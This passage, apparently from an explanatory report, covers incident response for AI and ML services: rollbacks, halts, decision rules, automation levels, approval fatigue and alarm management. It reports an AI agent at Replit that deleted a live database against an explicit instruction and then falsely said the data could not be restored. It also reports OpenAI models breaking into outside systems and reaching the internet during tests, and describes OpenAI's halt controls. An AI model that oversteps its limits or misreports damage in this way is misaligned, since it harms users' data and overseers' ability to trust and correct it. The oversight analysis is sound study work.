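|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A working earlier version and the data and settings that go with it | Brings back old bugs and security flaws; may not fit data stored since |
| Moving traffic | Healthy servers with spare capacity | Can overload those servers |
| Fallback model or rule | A tested substitute that accepts the same inputs | Lowers quality; a bad default can be worse than no answer |
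| Abstention and handover to people | A way to pick out risky cases, and enough staff | Creates queues and delays |
| Narrower scope of use | Knowledge of which uses fail, and a way to turn them off | Removes the service from people for whom it worked |
| Rate limits | A count of requests for each user or job | Slows legitimate users and leaves some of the harm |
| Full halt | A control that does not depend on the faulty system | Stops everything that relies on the system and may leave a backlog |

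Moving traffic is safe only if the destination has enough spare capacity. If four equal data centres each run at 80% of capacity and an operator closes one, the other three have to run at about 107%. The fault can also be in the routing itself, as it was in an incident at Anthropic.

A fallback has to suit whatever uses its output. During Cloudflare's outage, the fallback bot score of zero made real people look like automated visitors. If the score had been clearly marked as missing, customers could have chosen whether to admit visitors without one.

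Handing cases to people can take more staff than a team has. The 4,000 daily messages in the earlier abstention example would take 133 hours a day at two minutes each, enough work for about 17 people on eight-hour days.

Rate limits suit harm that grows with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. If every answer is equally likely to be wrong, halving the number of answers halves the benefit along with the harm. Narrowing the scope is more precise. The options O'Brien and colleagues list include blocking particular users, banning high-stakes applications and cutting off a model's access to tools.

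After a full halt, an operator may have to deal with the requests that piled up. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests an hour and can process 1,250. A two-hour halt leaves 2,000 requests waiting. The service can clear only 250 of these an hour while keeping up with new requests, so it needs eight hours to catch up. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk about Google's machine-learning systems, McGlohon recommends three preparations for backlogs: a way to slow senders down, an order of priority for the work, and spare capacity for recovery.

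Operators can combine a quick partial action with a slower complete one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before starting the full rollback.

### When a rollback does not help

A rollback can only undo a change that someone made to the system. It would not have helped the yarn shop when the weather changed demand, or the hospital when a heart procedure became faster. An operator can check for this kind of outside change by running the old version on a sample of today's requests. If it makes as many mistakes as the new one, a rollback is unlikely to help.

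Stored data can also make a new version harder to roll back. McGlohon points out that a machine-learning system's programs, configuration and data can all change, at every stage from preparing inputs to serving predictions. Restoring only one of these can leave the system inconsistent. Suppose a company changes the model that turns text into vectors for search and re-encodes all its documents. If it then rolls back only the part that encodes users' questions, it creates the same mismatch that went unnoticed for nine days in Paul and Nandy's case. It also has to restore the old document vectors and use the old model to encode every document added since. If it has deleted the old vectors, it has to re-encode every document, which takes about five and a half hours for ten million documents at 500 a second.

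An automatic process may also undo the rollback. A model that retrains every night on corrupted data will be faulty again the next morning unless someone stops the training or repairs the data. For the same reason, Cloudflare's engineers stopped new configuration files from spreading before they put the old one back.

Sometimes the old version is unavailable or unsafe. A company that uses another firm's model cannot return to a version the provider has retired. An older version may also contain a security flaw that the new one fixed, or the same weakness that caused the incident. O'Brien and colleagues list withdrawing earlier versions along with the current one as an option when it is unclear whether an earlier version would solve the problem.

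### A rule for deciding whether to act

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the harm that an action would avert if it is, and C the cost of the action if it turns out to be needless. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected harm averted exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

pL > (1 − p)C

About 11% of monitor alerts for Microsoft's generative-AI services were false alarms, so the probability p that an average alert was real was about 0.89. Dividing 0.89 by 0.11 gives 8.1, so acting on an average alert is worthwhile unless a needless action would do more than about eight times as much harm as acting on a real incident could prevent. For a particular alert, p may be much higher or lower.

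L includes only future harm that the action would prevent. It shrinks as an incident goes on, and it is small if the problem is about to end by itself. About a fifth of the severe incidents at Microsoft ended that way.

The simple rule assumes that the action always works and does no harm in a real incident. Let w be the chance that it works, and D the harm it does when the incident is real. The rule becomes:

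p(wL − D) > (1 − p)C

If D is larger than wL, the action does more harm than good even when the alert is certainly real.

This correction can change the answer a great deal. Switching off an assistant deprives its users of about the same amount of service whether the alert was right or wrong. D is then roughly equal to C, and the rule simplifies to:

pwL > C

With p at 0.89 and an action that always works, C must now be below 0.89 times L, whereas the simple rule allowed up to eight times L. If the action works only half the time, C must be below 0.45 times L. The limit of eight times L therefore applies only to actions that do almost no harm when the incident is real, such as withdrawing a version that has no useful new features.

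Suppose the message-sorting model has a suspected fault that would waste 100 hours of staff and customer time over the next two hours. The operator has three options, each of which costs the same whether or not the fault is real:

| | Rollback | Staff sort all refund messages | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working (w) | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Cost in hours (C = D) | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| Worth doing if p exceeds | 8% | 38% | 80% |
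| Expected gain at p = 0.89 | 48 hours | 41 hours | 9 hours |
| Expected gain at p = 0.30 | 13 hours | −6 hours | −50 hours |

The rollback is the best first action at both probabilities, although it fails 40% of the time. If errors continue afterwards, the operator has lost little and has learned that the new version was probably not the only cause. This inference is safe only if nothing else changed at the same time, which is a reason to take one action at a time unless the harm is too urgent to wait.

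The numbers in such a calculation will usually be rough guesses, but a team can still agree on approximate costs before an incident and write the resulting limits into its runbooks. It should estimate w from its own past attempts at each action. It can't estimate w from the Microsoft study, which counts the incidents that rollbacks ended but not the rollbacks that failed.

### How much explanation an action needs

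An explanation is useful before an action if it could change p, w or the choice of action. A full halt needs almost no explanation, since it stops the model's output whatever the cause. But it is very disruptive, so the operator needs to be fairly sure that the incident is real and serious. A rollback causes little disruption, so weak evidence of an incident is enough. Its chance of working depends on the cause, though, so the operator should at least check whether the problem began with a release. Narrowing the scope requires a drill-down that finds the affected slice.

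The same reasoning shows how long to wait for a check. Suppose a check can establish whether the alert is real, and let H be the extra harm that occurs during the wait. If acting at once would already pay, waiting is better only when:

(1 − p)C > pwH

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding a needless action, and the right side is the expected loss from acting late. In the message-sorting example, the fault wastes 50 hours of people's time every hour. At p = 0.89, a check before a full halt is worth the wait if it takes less than about 12 minutes. The limit before a rollback is just over one minute, which is enough time for an operator to glance at the release log but not to read a long diagnosis.

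These limits are generous because real checks are rarely conclusive. An operator doesn't have to choose between diagnosis and containment if both can happen at the same time, for example when a colleague starts the rollback.

### Waymo's pause of freeway rides

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running its driverless taxis on the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo complied and voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

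Waymo paused commercial freeway rides but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists would also continue. Such tests can provide evidence about the fault without exposing passengers to it.

The pause works regardless of why the cars misjudged the closures, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway work zone. It gives no protection at roadworks on ordinary streets, though traffic there is slower.

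The potential harm was serious because people work on foot in these zones, while the pause mainly delays passengers and costs Waymo money. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published an estimate of either harm. If a pause would prevent 50 times as much harm as it causes when the fault is real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 2%. The same reasoning makes the wider pause reasonable. The order covered only California, but if the cars elsewhere use the same driving software, the California incidents are evidence about them too.

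Road workers bear much of the risk while Waymo bears much of the cost of a pause, so a company that counted only its own losses would put L too low and act too late. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI developers, who may lose business to less cautious competitors if they withdraw a model. They suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives as remedies.

The history of the case shows why containment is not enough. According to Technopolis News, the DMV found that cars kept entering work zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt of freeway rides in the state that year. The earlier fixes had evidently not removed the cause. The DMV will keep the new restriction until Waymo demonstrates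 effective corrective action, so resuming the rides requires a much better explanation of the failures than pausing them did.

### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI has built a way to fully halt the jobs in which it trains and tests its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these jobs and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of safeguards from training to release, also covers the system.

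A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped.
2. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

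The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions temporarily instead of checking them on every request. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

The position of the check matters. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the halt works whether or not a researcher's own program includes a stop function. The operator doesn't need to know what the job is doing or why. But refusing further output cannot undo actions the model has already taken, and a program it started earlier might keep running.

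Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests from all the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. In research, such a breakdown delays experiments, but in a public service the same design could turn a fault in the control system into an outage for every customer. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have a separate arrangement for withdrawing models and handling emergencies.

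OpenAI used a broad halt in July 2026, after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face during an internal test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. A significant number were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, so even a halt that affects no customers can have a large C.

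Under the August document, when a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, on-call teams are also expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to find out why the model behaved as it did.

Half an hour is still a long time if the alert is real. By the waiting rule, if half of such alerts are real and a pause always works, checking for 30 minutes before pausing is better only when a needless pause does more harm than a real violation would do in that time. That is unlikely for a job that may be inside another company's systems, especially if staff can resume it after a false alarm. Pausing first and checking afterwards would be safer. OpenAI has since moved in this direction for one kind of alert. Its November account describes an automatic stop when monitoring detects that a model has reached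 the internet.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in a training run reached the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The expected automatic stop did not happen, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A 35-second halt would have helped only if the decision to use it had come much sooner.

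## Who starts the action: proposals, approvals and automatic response

At OpenAI, staff had to step in when an expected automatic stop did not happen. Before an incident, a team has to decide which actions software may start by itself, which need a person's approval, and what happens if nobody answers.

### Four functions and ten levels

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the standard scheme for describing such arrangements in 2000. It divides the work into four functions: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In an incident, these might be reading the logs, inferring that a new release is at fault, deciding to roll it back and doing so. Software can do nearly all of one function and none of another. Adtributor, for example, automated much of the analysis but left the choice of action to people.

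For choosing and carrying out an action, the scheme has ten levels:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
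| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 4 to 7 matter most for incidents. At level 4 the software proposes an action, at level 5 it waits for approval before acting, at level 6 it acts unless someone vetoes, and at level 7 it acts and reports what it did. Levels 4 to 6 are semi-automated response, and level 7 is fully automatic. Levels 8 to 10 are poorly suited to incidents, because an operator who doesn't know about an action can mistake its effects for part of the fault.

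### A faulty release at night

Suppose the company with the message-sorting model releases a new version at 01:00. The old version sorted 8% of messages wrongly, and the new one sorts 18% wrongly. At 1,000 messages an hour, that is 100 extra mistakes an hour. At 02:00 a monitor raises an alert, and the response software selects a rollback. The software can perform it in five minutes, while a person working by hand needs ten.

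The operator on call is asleep. In the first case below, they wake up, log in and finish checking the evidence at 02:20. In the second, they miss the alert and aren't ready to decide until 08:00.

| Arrangement | Extra mistakes after the alert, operator ready at 02:20 | Operator ready at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal: the operator rolls back by hand | 50 | 617 |
| Approval: the operator presses a button | 42 | 608 |
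| Veto: the software waits ten minutes, then acts | 25 | 25 |
| Act and report: the software acts at once | 8 | 8 |

Approval saves only a few minutes compared with a proposal. The difference between approval and veto is much larger, because when nobody responds, a system that needs approval leaves the faulty version in use, while one that allows a veto goes ahead with the rollback.

If the alert is false, an operator who is ready at 02:20 can still refuse a proposal or a request for approval. With the ten-minute veto, the needless rollback has already happened by then. A 20-minute window would give this operator a chance to object, but a real incident would then last as long as it does when approval is required.

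A team can therefore estimate whether a veto window is worthwhile. Suppose operators finish checking within ten minutes half the time and recognise 80% of the false alerts they check. The window then prevents 40% of needless rollbacks, but it adds about 17 wrongly sorted messages to every real incident. If 89% of alerts are real, the window is worthwhile only when a needless rollback does at least as much harm as about 340 wrongly sorted messages. That could be true if the new version includes an urgent security fix. For a routine update, rolling back at once and reporting it is probably better. The estimate leaves out mistaken vetoes of needed rollbacks, which would make the window even less worthwhile.

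### Bainbridge's ironies

The calculation treats the operator's skill as fixed, but automation can change it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about this, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

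Taking over requires skills and knowledge that fade without use, and an up-to-date picture of the system. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that picture. They are also likely to face an unusual problem, since the automation would otherwise have handled it, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

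Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it works faster and considers more data than they can. They can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, even though the designers may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

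At the message-sorting company, software might perform every routine rollback for a year. The operator's first manual rollback would then be one that the software couldn't complete, perhaps because the old version no longer works with the stored data.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People can handle slower failures if they have practised for them. The best automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

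Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a system that keeps moving requests away from failing servers can hold the error rate steady until too few healthy servers remain. She therefore recommends that automation monitor unusual changes and fail obviously.

### Experiments on the trade-off

Bainbridge's paper builds on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Later researchers tested whether people who have had more automation do worse after it breaks down. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when software takes over more functions or works at a higher level within one.

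Their reply summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a correlation from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
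| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was correlated with better routine performance, worse performance after a breakdown and lower awareness. Workload also fell, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlations measure how consistently the outcomes changed, not by how much, so operators can't use them to estimate how many minutes they would lose to a breakdown.

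The effect looked strongest where automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weak evidence that the boundary is sharp. If the boundary is real, even software that only proposes a rollback has crossed it, because the operator no longer has to work out what to do.

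Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews follow procedures, and its degree of automation ranged from none to high. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, and it improved their awareness on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

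Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else, because a valve in the plant failed while the support system kept working. They also pointed out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. They noted that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, but accepted that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real workplaces.

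Both kinds of failure occur in AI incidents. When a deployed model fails and the response software works, the operator is in the same position as the simulator crews, and more automation may well help. When the response software is down or recommends the wrong action, the meta-analysis is more relevant. A team can't choose which failure it will face, so the simulator result is not a reason to stop practising without the software.

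### AI agents and approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This "approval fatigue" makes approval at level 5 close to automatic action, though a person still appears to be responsible.

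Operators find it hard to stay attentive when harmful requests are rare. If an agent asks for 100 approvals a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, the operator sees a harmful request about once every 20 days. Any refusal in between is probably a mistake that slows down the work, so the operator learns to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not measure it. Developers may treat an approval as a sign of success and train the next model on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident, oversimplified summaries, which make careless approval even easier. Most of the evidence they cite on fading skills comes from people who use AI for tasks such as writing and programming, and one study measured brain activity during essay writing. This evidence does not establish how quickly an on-call operator would lose the ability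 to handle an incident.

The first of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people have to authorise an agent's actions, not just evaluate results as they do with a search engine, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between the tasks doesn't rule out adaptation, and only long-term studies of operators could show whether it happens.

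The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees but notes that people rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can bias them towards the agent's view. The fraud-review trial described earlier supports this, because explanations raised reviewers' confidence without improving their decisions. Better tools also don't help a person who is exhausted after hours of approvals.

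The third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. The objection has a further weakness in incident response, where even a perfectly aligned agent can act on a faulty measurement or an outdated runbook.

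The paper's remedies include asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and letting software check whatever doesn't require judgement. An organisation can also plant known errors among the requests to test whether reviewers catch them, or monitor whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. The paper warns that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance. Asking for an independent judgement takes time, so it is better suited to a decision to delete data than to a reversible rollback at night.

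### Microsoft's guided response

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a widely used system that proposes actions and leaves the decision to people. It shows security analysts similar past incidents, classifies the current one as a real attack, a false alarm or harmless activity, and recommends containment, which can mean containing a user account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine.

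Two models learn every week from analysts' past decisions, and the system produces new suggestions every 15 minutes. It shows only suggestions that are expected to be right at least 90% of the time. At that threshold, it gives a verdict on 41% of incidents and recommends an action for 62% of alerts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision of verdicts, before the 90% limit | 87% |
| Precision of recommended actions | 99% |
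| Similar incidents that experts judged relevant | 94% |
| Positive responses from customers | 89% |

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks. The test used only alerts on which an analyst had taken one of the three actions, so the model had to choose an action but not decide whether one was needed. In the largest regions, analysts had contained an account in 86% of these cases, so a program that always recommended containing the account would have been right equally often.

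The figure for missed attacks needs a similar correction. In one region, the model mistook 220 of 1,149 real attacks for something harmless, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib report 2.4% because they divide the 220 by all 9,160 incidents, including those that weren't attacks. Hiding the less certain verdicts should reduce the 19%, but an operator who closed every incident that the model called harmless would still be taking a larger risk than one would expect from the 2.4% figure.

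Customers' responses show whether they confirmed or dismissed a suggestion, but not whether incidents ended sooner or did less damage, and people sometimes accept wrong advice. This limitation is common. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on AI in fields where failures can kill people and found that studies mostly measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes.

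Freitas and Gharib explain that the system doesn't act alone because an automatic action could disable a critical part of a customer's business. They would want around 99% confidence before allowing one, which is often out of reach. Under the simple cost rule in the previous section, a 99% threshold makes sense if a needless action does 99 times as much harm as a needed one prevents. That may be true of a hospital's main server but is unlikely for one employee's laptop. A single threshold for all actions is therefore too strict for some and possibly too lax for others.

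### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in which automation acted alone and the checks its designers had built in failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the outage from 11:48 PM on 19 October to 2:20 PM the next day, Pacific time. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, and traces it to a hidden defect in the automatic management of DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses.

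The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes the two parts of this automation. A planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests over servers, and writes plans that set how much traffic each one should receive. Three enactors, one in each group of data centres, apply the plans to the directory. AWS ran three so that plans could still be applied if one failed.

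The defect was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which processes happen to finish:

1. One enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, that check was out of date.
2. A second enactor applied a much newer plan and then began to delete old ones.
3. The slow enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
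4. The second enactor's clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now in use. That removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the enactors could repair, so engineers had to restore them by hand. The three enactors protected AWS against the loss of one machine, but they could not check one another's decisions. A simple rule at the last step, such as a ban on deleting a plan in use or publishing an empty list of addresses, would have stopped this sequence.

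DynamoDB's errors ended at 2:40 AM, but from 5:30 AM a second piece of automation caused connection errors on some load balancers. New servers had entered service before their network settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks though nothing was wrong with them. The system repeatedly removed them and returned them when they passed. This extra work slowed the health checks, which led the system to take more healthy capacity out of use. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic removal.

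Removing an unhealthy server is a sensible containment action, and it usually works without anyone noticing. It failed here because the signal was wrong for many servers at once and nothing limited how much capacity the system could remove. AWS said it would add such a limit. It also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it had fixed the race condition and added further protections.

### An agent that deleted a production database

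An AI agent that has permission to delete data can do similar damage just by using that permission, without a hidden race condition. Mitchell and colleagues cite a July 2025 case involving the programming agent of Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing the agent and had told it to make no further changes. It then deleted the live database of the application they were building and wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

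Lemkin had only asked the model to follow his instruction, and nothing in the surrounding software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These measures work even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. The false report about recovery is another reason to check an agent's account of damage against the system before giving up on a repair.

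### What distinguishes the helpful cases from the harmful ones

| | Microsoft's guided response | AWS's DNS clean-up | AWS's server removal | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse the action? | Yes, by releasing the account or machine | Yes, but only by hand | Yes, after switching off the automation | Yes, because a recoverable copy existed |
| Reach | Usually one account or machine | A database service for a whole region | Many load balancers in the region | One application's entire live database |
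| Check before the action | An analyst | A check that was already out of date | A health check that misread new servers | None that the agent could not ignore |
| Time to veto | As long as the analyst needs | None | None | None |
| Feedback loop | Possible, through weekly training | None, but the deletion blocked automatic repair | Yes, removals slowed the health checks | None |

People eventually undid the damage in all of these cases, so the time it took matters more than reversibility in telling them apart. An analyst can release a wrongly contained account in minutes, while AWS needed almost three hours to restore DynamoDB and much longer to recover from the consequences.

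In the harmful cases, a single decision could affect a whole service, and it took effect without an independent check. If each decision had affected less of the service, all three mistakes would have been minor faults. The lack of a veto doesn't distinguish these cases well from the harmless ones either. Nobody could have approved every routine change to AWS's directory, and removing one broken server needs no discussion.

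Microsoft's system also has a feedback loop. Its models learn from analysts' decisions, so if analysts accept a wrong suggestion often enough, the next version may learn it as correct. One way to detect this would be to have analysts grade some incidents without seeing the suggestion.

These few cases can't show how often automatic action helps or harms. A successful automatic rollback probably goes unreported because customers barely notice it, while a failure that stops many popular services gets a detailed public account. A team can get better evidence by recording every automatic action on its own systems, including those that nobody had to correct.

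### What engineers want

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft in July 2025 about where they wanted help from AI and where they did not. For infrastructure and operations, 101 people gave substantive answers:

| Tool they wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Help with alerts and the first stage of an incident | 40.6% |
| Help with setting up and repairing release systems | 33.7% |
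| A prioritised list of maintenance work | 16.8% |
| Help with sorting customer support requests | 11.9% |

The most popular tool would collect related logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, then give the engineer a short report on the likely causes and what remains unknown. In the terms of the 2000 scheme, these engineers wanted a high degree of automation for collecting and analysing information, but very little for actions. They ruled out autonomous rollbacks, changes to security policy and anything that could lose data, and one wrote that AI should have no permission "to do anything but read and alert".

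Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that developers draw this line to protect their professional identity and accountability, so better models alone are unlikely to move it. But some of the answers suggest that the line also depends on how capable the models are. One engineer opposed automatic repairs because an agent would lack the background and history to make the correct decision. Models have improved a great deal since July 2025, and only repeating the survey could show whether the line has moved.

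The survey also asked everyone what AI should not handle, which encourages people to name limits. It did not ask them to weigh a needless rollback against hours of wrong answers. In the night-time example, banning all automatic rollbacks leads to about 600 extra mistakes if the operator misses the alert. The engineers' rule makes sense for deleting data or changing security settings, but applying it to a tested rollback of a single model release gives up a large benefit to avoid a small risk.

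### Safeguards on automatic action

A team that lets software act can limit the damage from a wrong decision, even if it can't predict what the mistake will be.

**Limits on reach** restrict what the software can change. Response software for the message-sorting model might have permission only to switch between two approved versions of that model, so it couldn't delete a database, whatever its diagnosis. The limit has to be in the permissions because the software might not follow an instruction in a prompt. If a repair needs wider permission, an operator can grant it for that repair alone.

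**Rate caps** limit how much the software can do in a given time. Suppose a service has 40 servers, each at 60% of capacity, and needs at least 24 to carry the load. The team might let the software remove two servers every ten minutes and no more than ten in total, which would leave 30 servers at 80%. If a faulty health check reports that all 40 are broken, the software will have removed only four by the time an operator steps in 15 minutes later. But if the servers really are broken, the cap will also keep most of them in service until a person intervenes.

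**Staged action** starts with part of the traffic and continues only if the result is good. The response software could return half of the messages to the old version and compare the two halves. Distinguishing an error rate of 8% from one of 18%, with the usual 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of success, requires about 173 graded messages from each half. At 500 messages an hour per half, that takes around 21 minutes, during which the new version makes about 17 more mistakes than the old one. The operator then learns whether the release was at fault. If the rollback itself is risky, a smaller first stage would be safer, but the comparison would take longer.

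**Automatic expiry** ends an action after a fixed time unless someone renews it. As with approval and veto, the team has to decide what should happen if nobody responds. Expiry suits restrictions that a busy team may forget to remove, such as a lower request limit or a block on a user, which can safely lapse if the threat is minor. It is dangerous for a rollback, because it would bring back the faulty version while the operator is asleep, so a rollback should stay in place until someone has tested the new version. Expiry also works well for permissions, such as ending an agent's access to a live system an hour after an operator grants it.

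Some actions need a built-in delay. Instead of deleting a database immediately, software can make it inaccessible and erase it a week later. This uses some extra storage but gives people a week to notice a mistake, rather than the ten minutes of an ordinary veto window. When the company must erase data at once for legal reasons, it can't use this delay, so a person should have to approve the deletion.

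Repeated actions need a separate limit because the response software and an automatic release process could otherwise keep undoing each other's changes. The response software should act once, check a measure it did not use to decide on the action, and call a person if the problem continues. It should also list the actions it has already taken, because that person may have been asleep when they happened.

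## Which practices from industry carry over to AI tools

When response software stops and calls a person, that person has to understand the alert, know what steps to take and reach colleagues who have the authority to help. Chemical plants, fire services and online services have worked on these problems for decades. Their practices rely on assumptions about the systems they run that don't always hold for AI systems.

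### Alarm management in process plants

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people and caused damage that cost about £48 million to repair. A thunderstorm that morning had interrupted the power supply and started a fire, disrupting the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Operators tried for hours to keep the unit running. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut but appeared open on the control system. The liquid eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its report on the accident in 1997.

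In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, that the displays gave no overview of the process, and that operators had too little training for a long disturbance. It also concluded that the operators should have shut the unit down.

Alarm management tries to prevent such floods by limiting alarms to those an operator can act on. The British engineering association EEMUA first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. It includes these benchmarks for one operator:

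| Situation | Alarms | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | More than 1 per minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 per 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than 1 per 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

Under the American standard ISA-18.2, a similar number of alarms, about 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable. The standard defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Before adding an alarm, a team records what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it.

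Milford Haven shows how bad an alarm flood can get, but one accident can't establish the safe limit. The benchmarks come mostly from surveys and operators' experience, so they are rules of thumb. They also assume an operator who sits at a console for the whole shift, whereas the operator of an AI service is often asleep or doing other work. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) sets a much lower limit for people on call, two incidents per 12-hour shift, because handling one properly takes about six hours.

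Monitors on models can easily exceed that limit. Suppose the message-sorting company checks the accuracy of 50 slices every hour, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. On a day when nothing is wrong, it gets 60 false alarms. This is well below 150, but it means two or three an hour all night. To average one false alarm a week, the risk per check must be only 1 in 8,400. By Miller's formula, the company then needs about 2.8 times as many graded messages per slice to detect the same fault. It would need less grading if it woke the operator only for slices where a fault can't wait until morning, and put the rest in a daily report.

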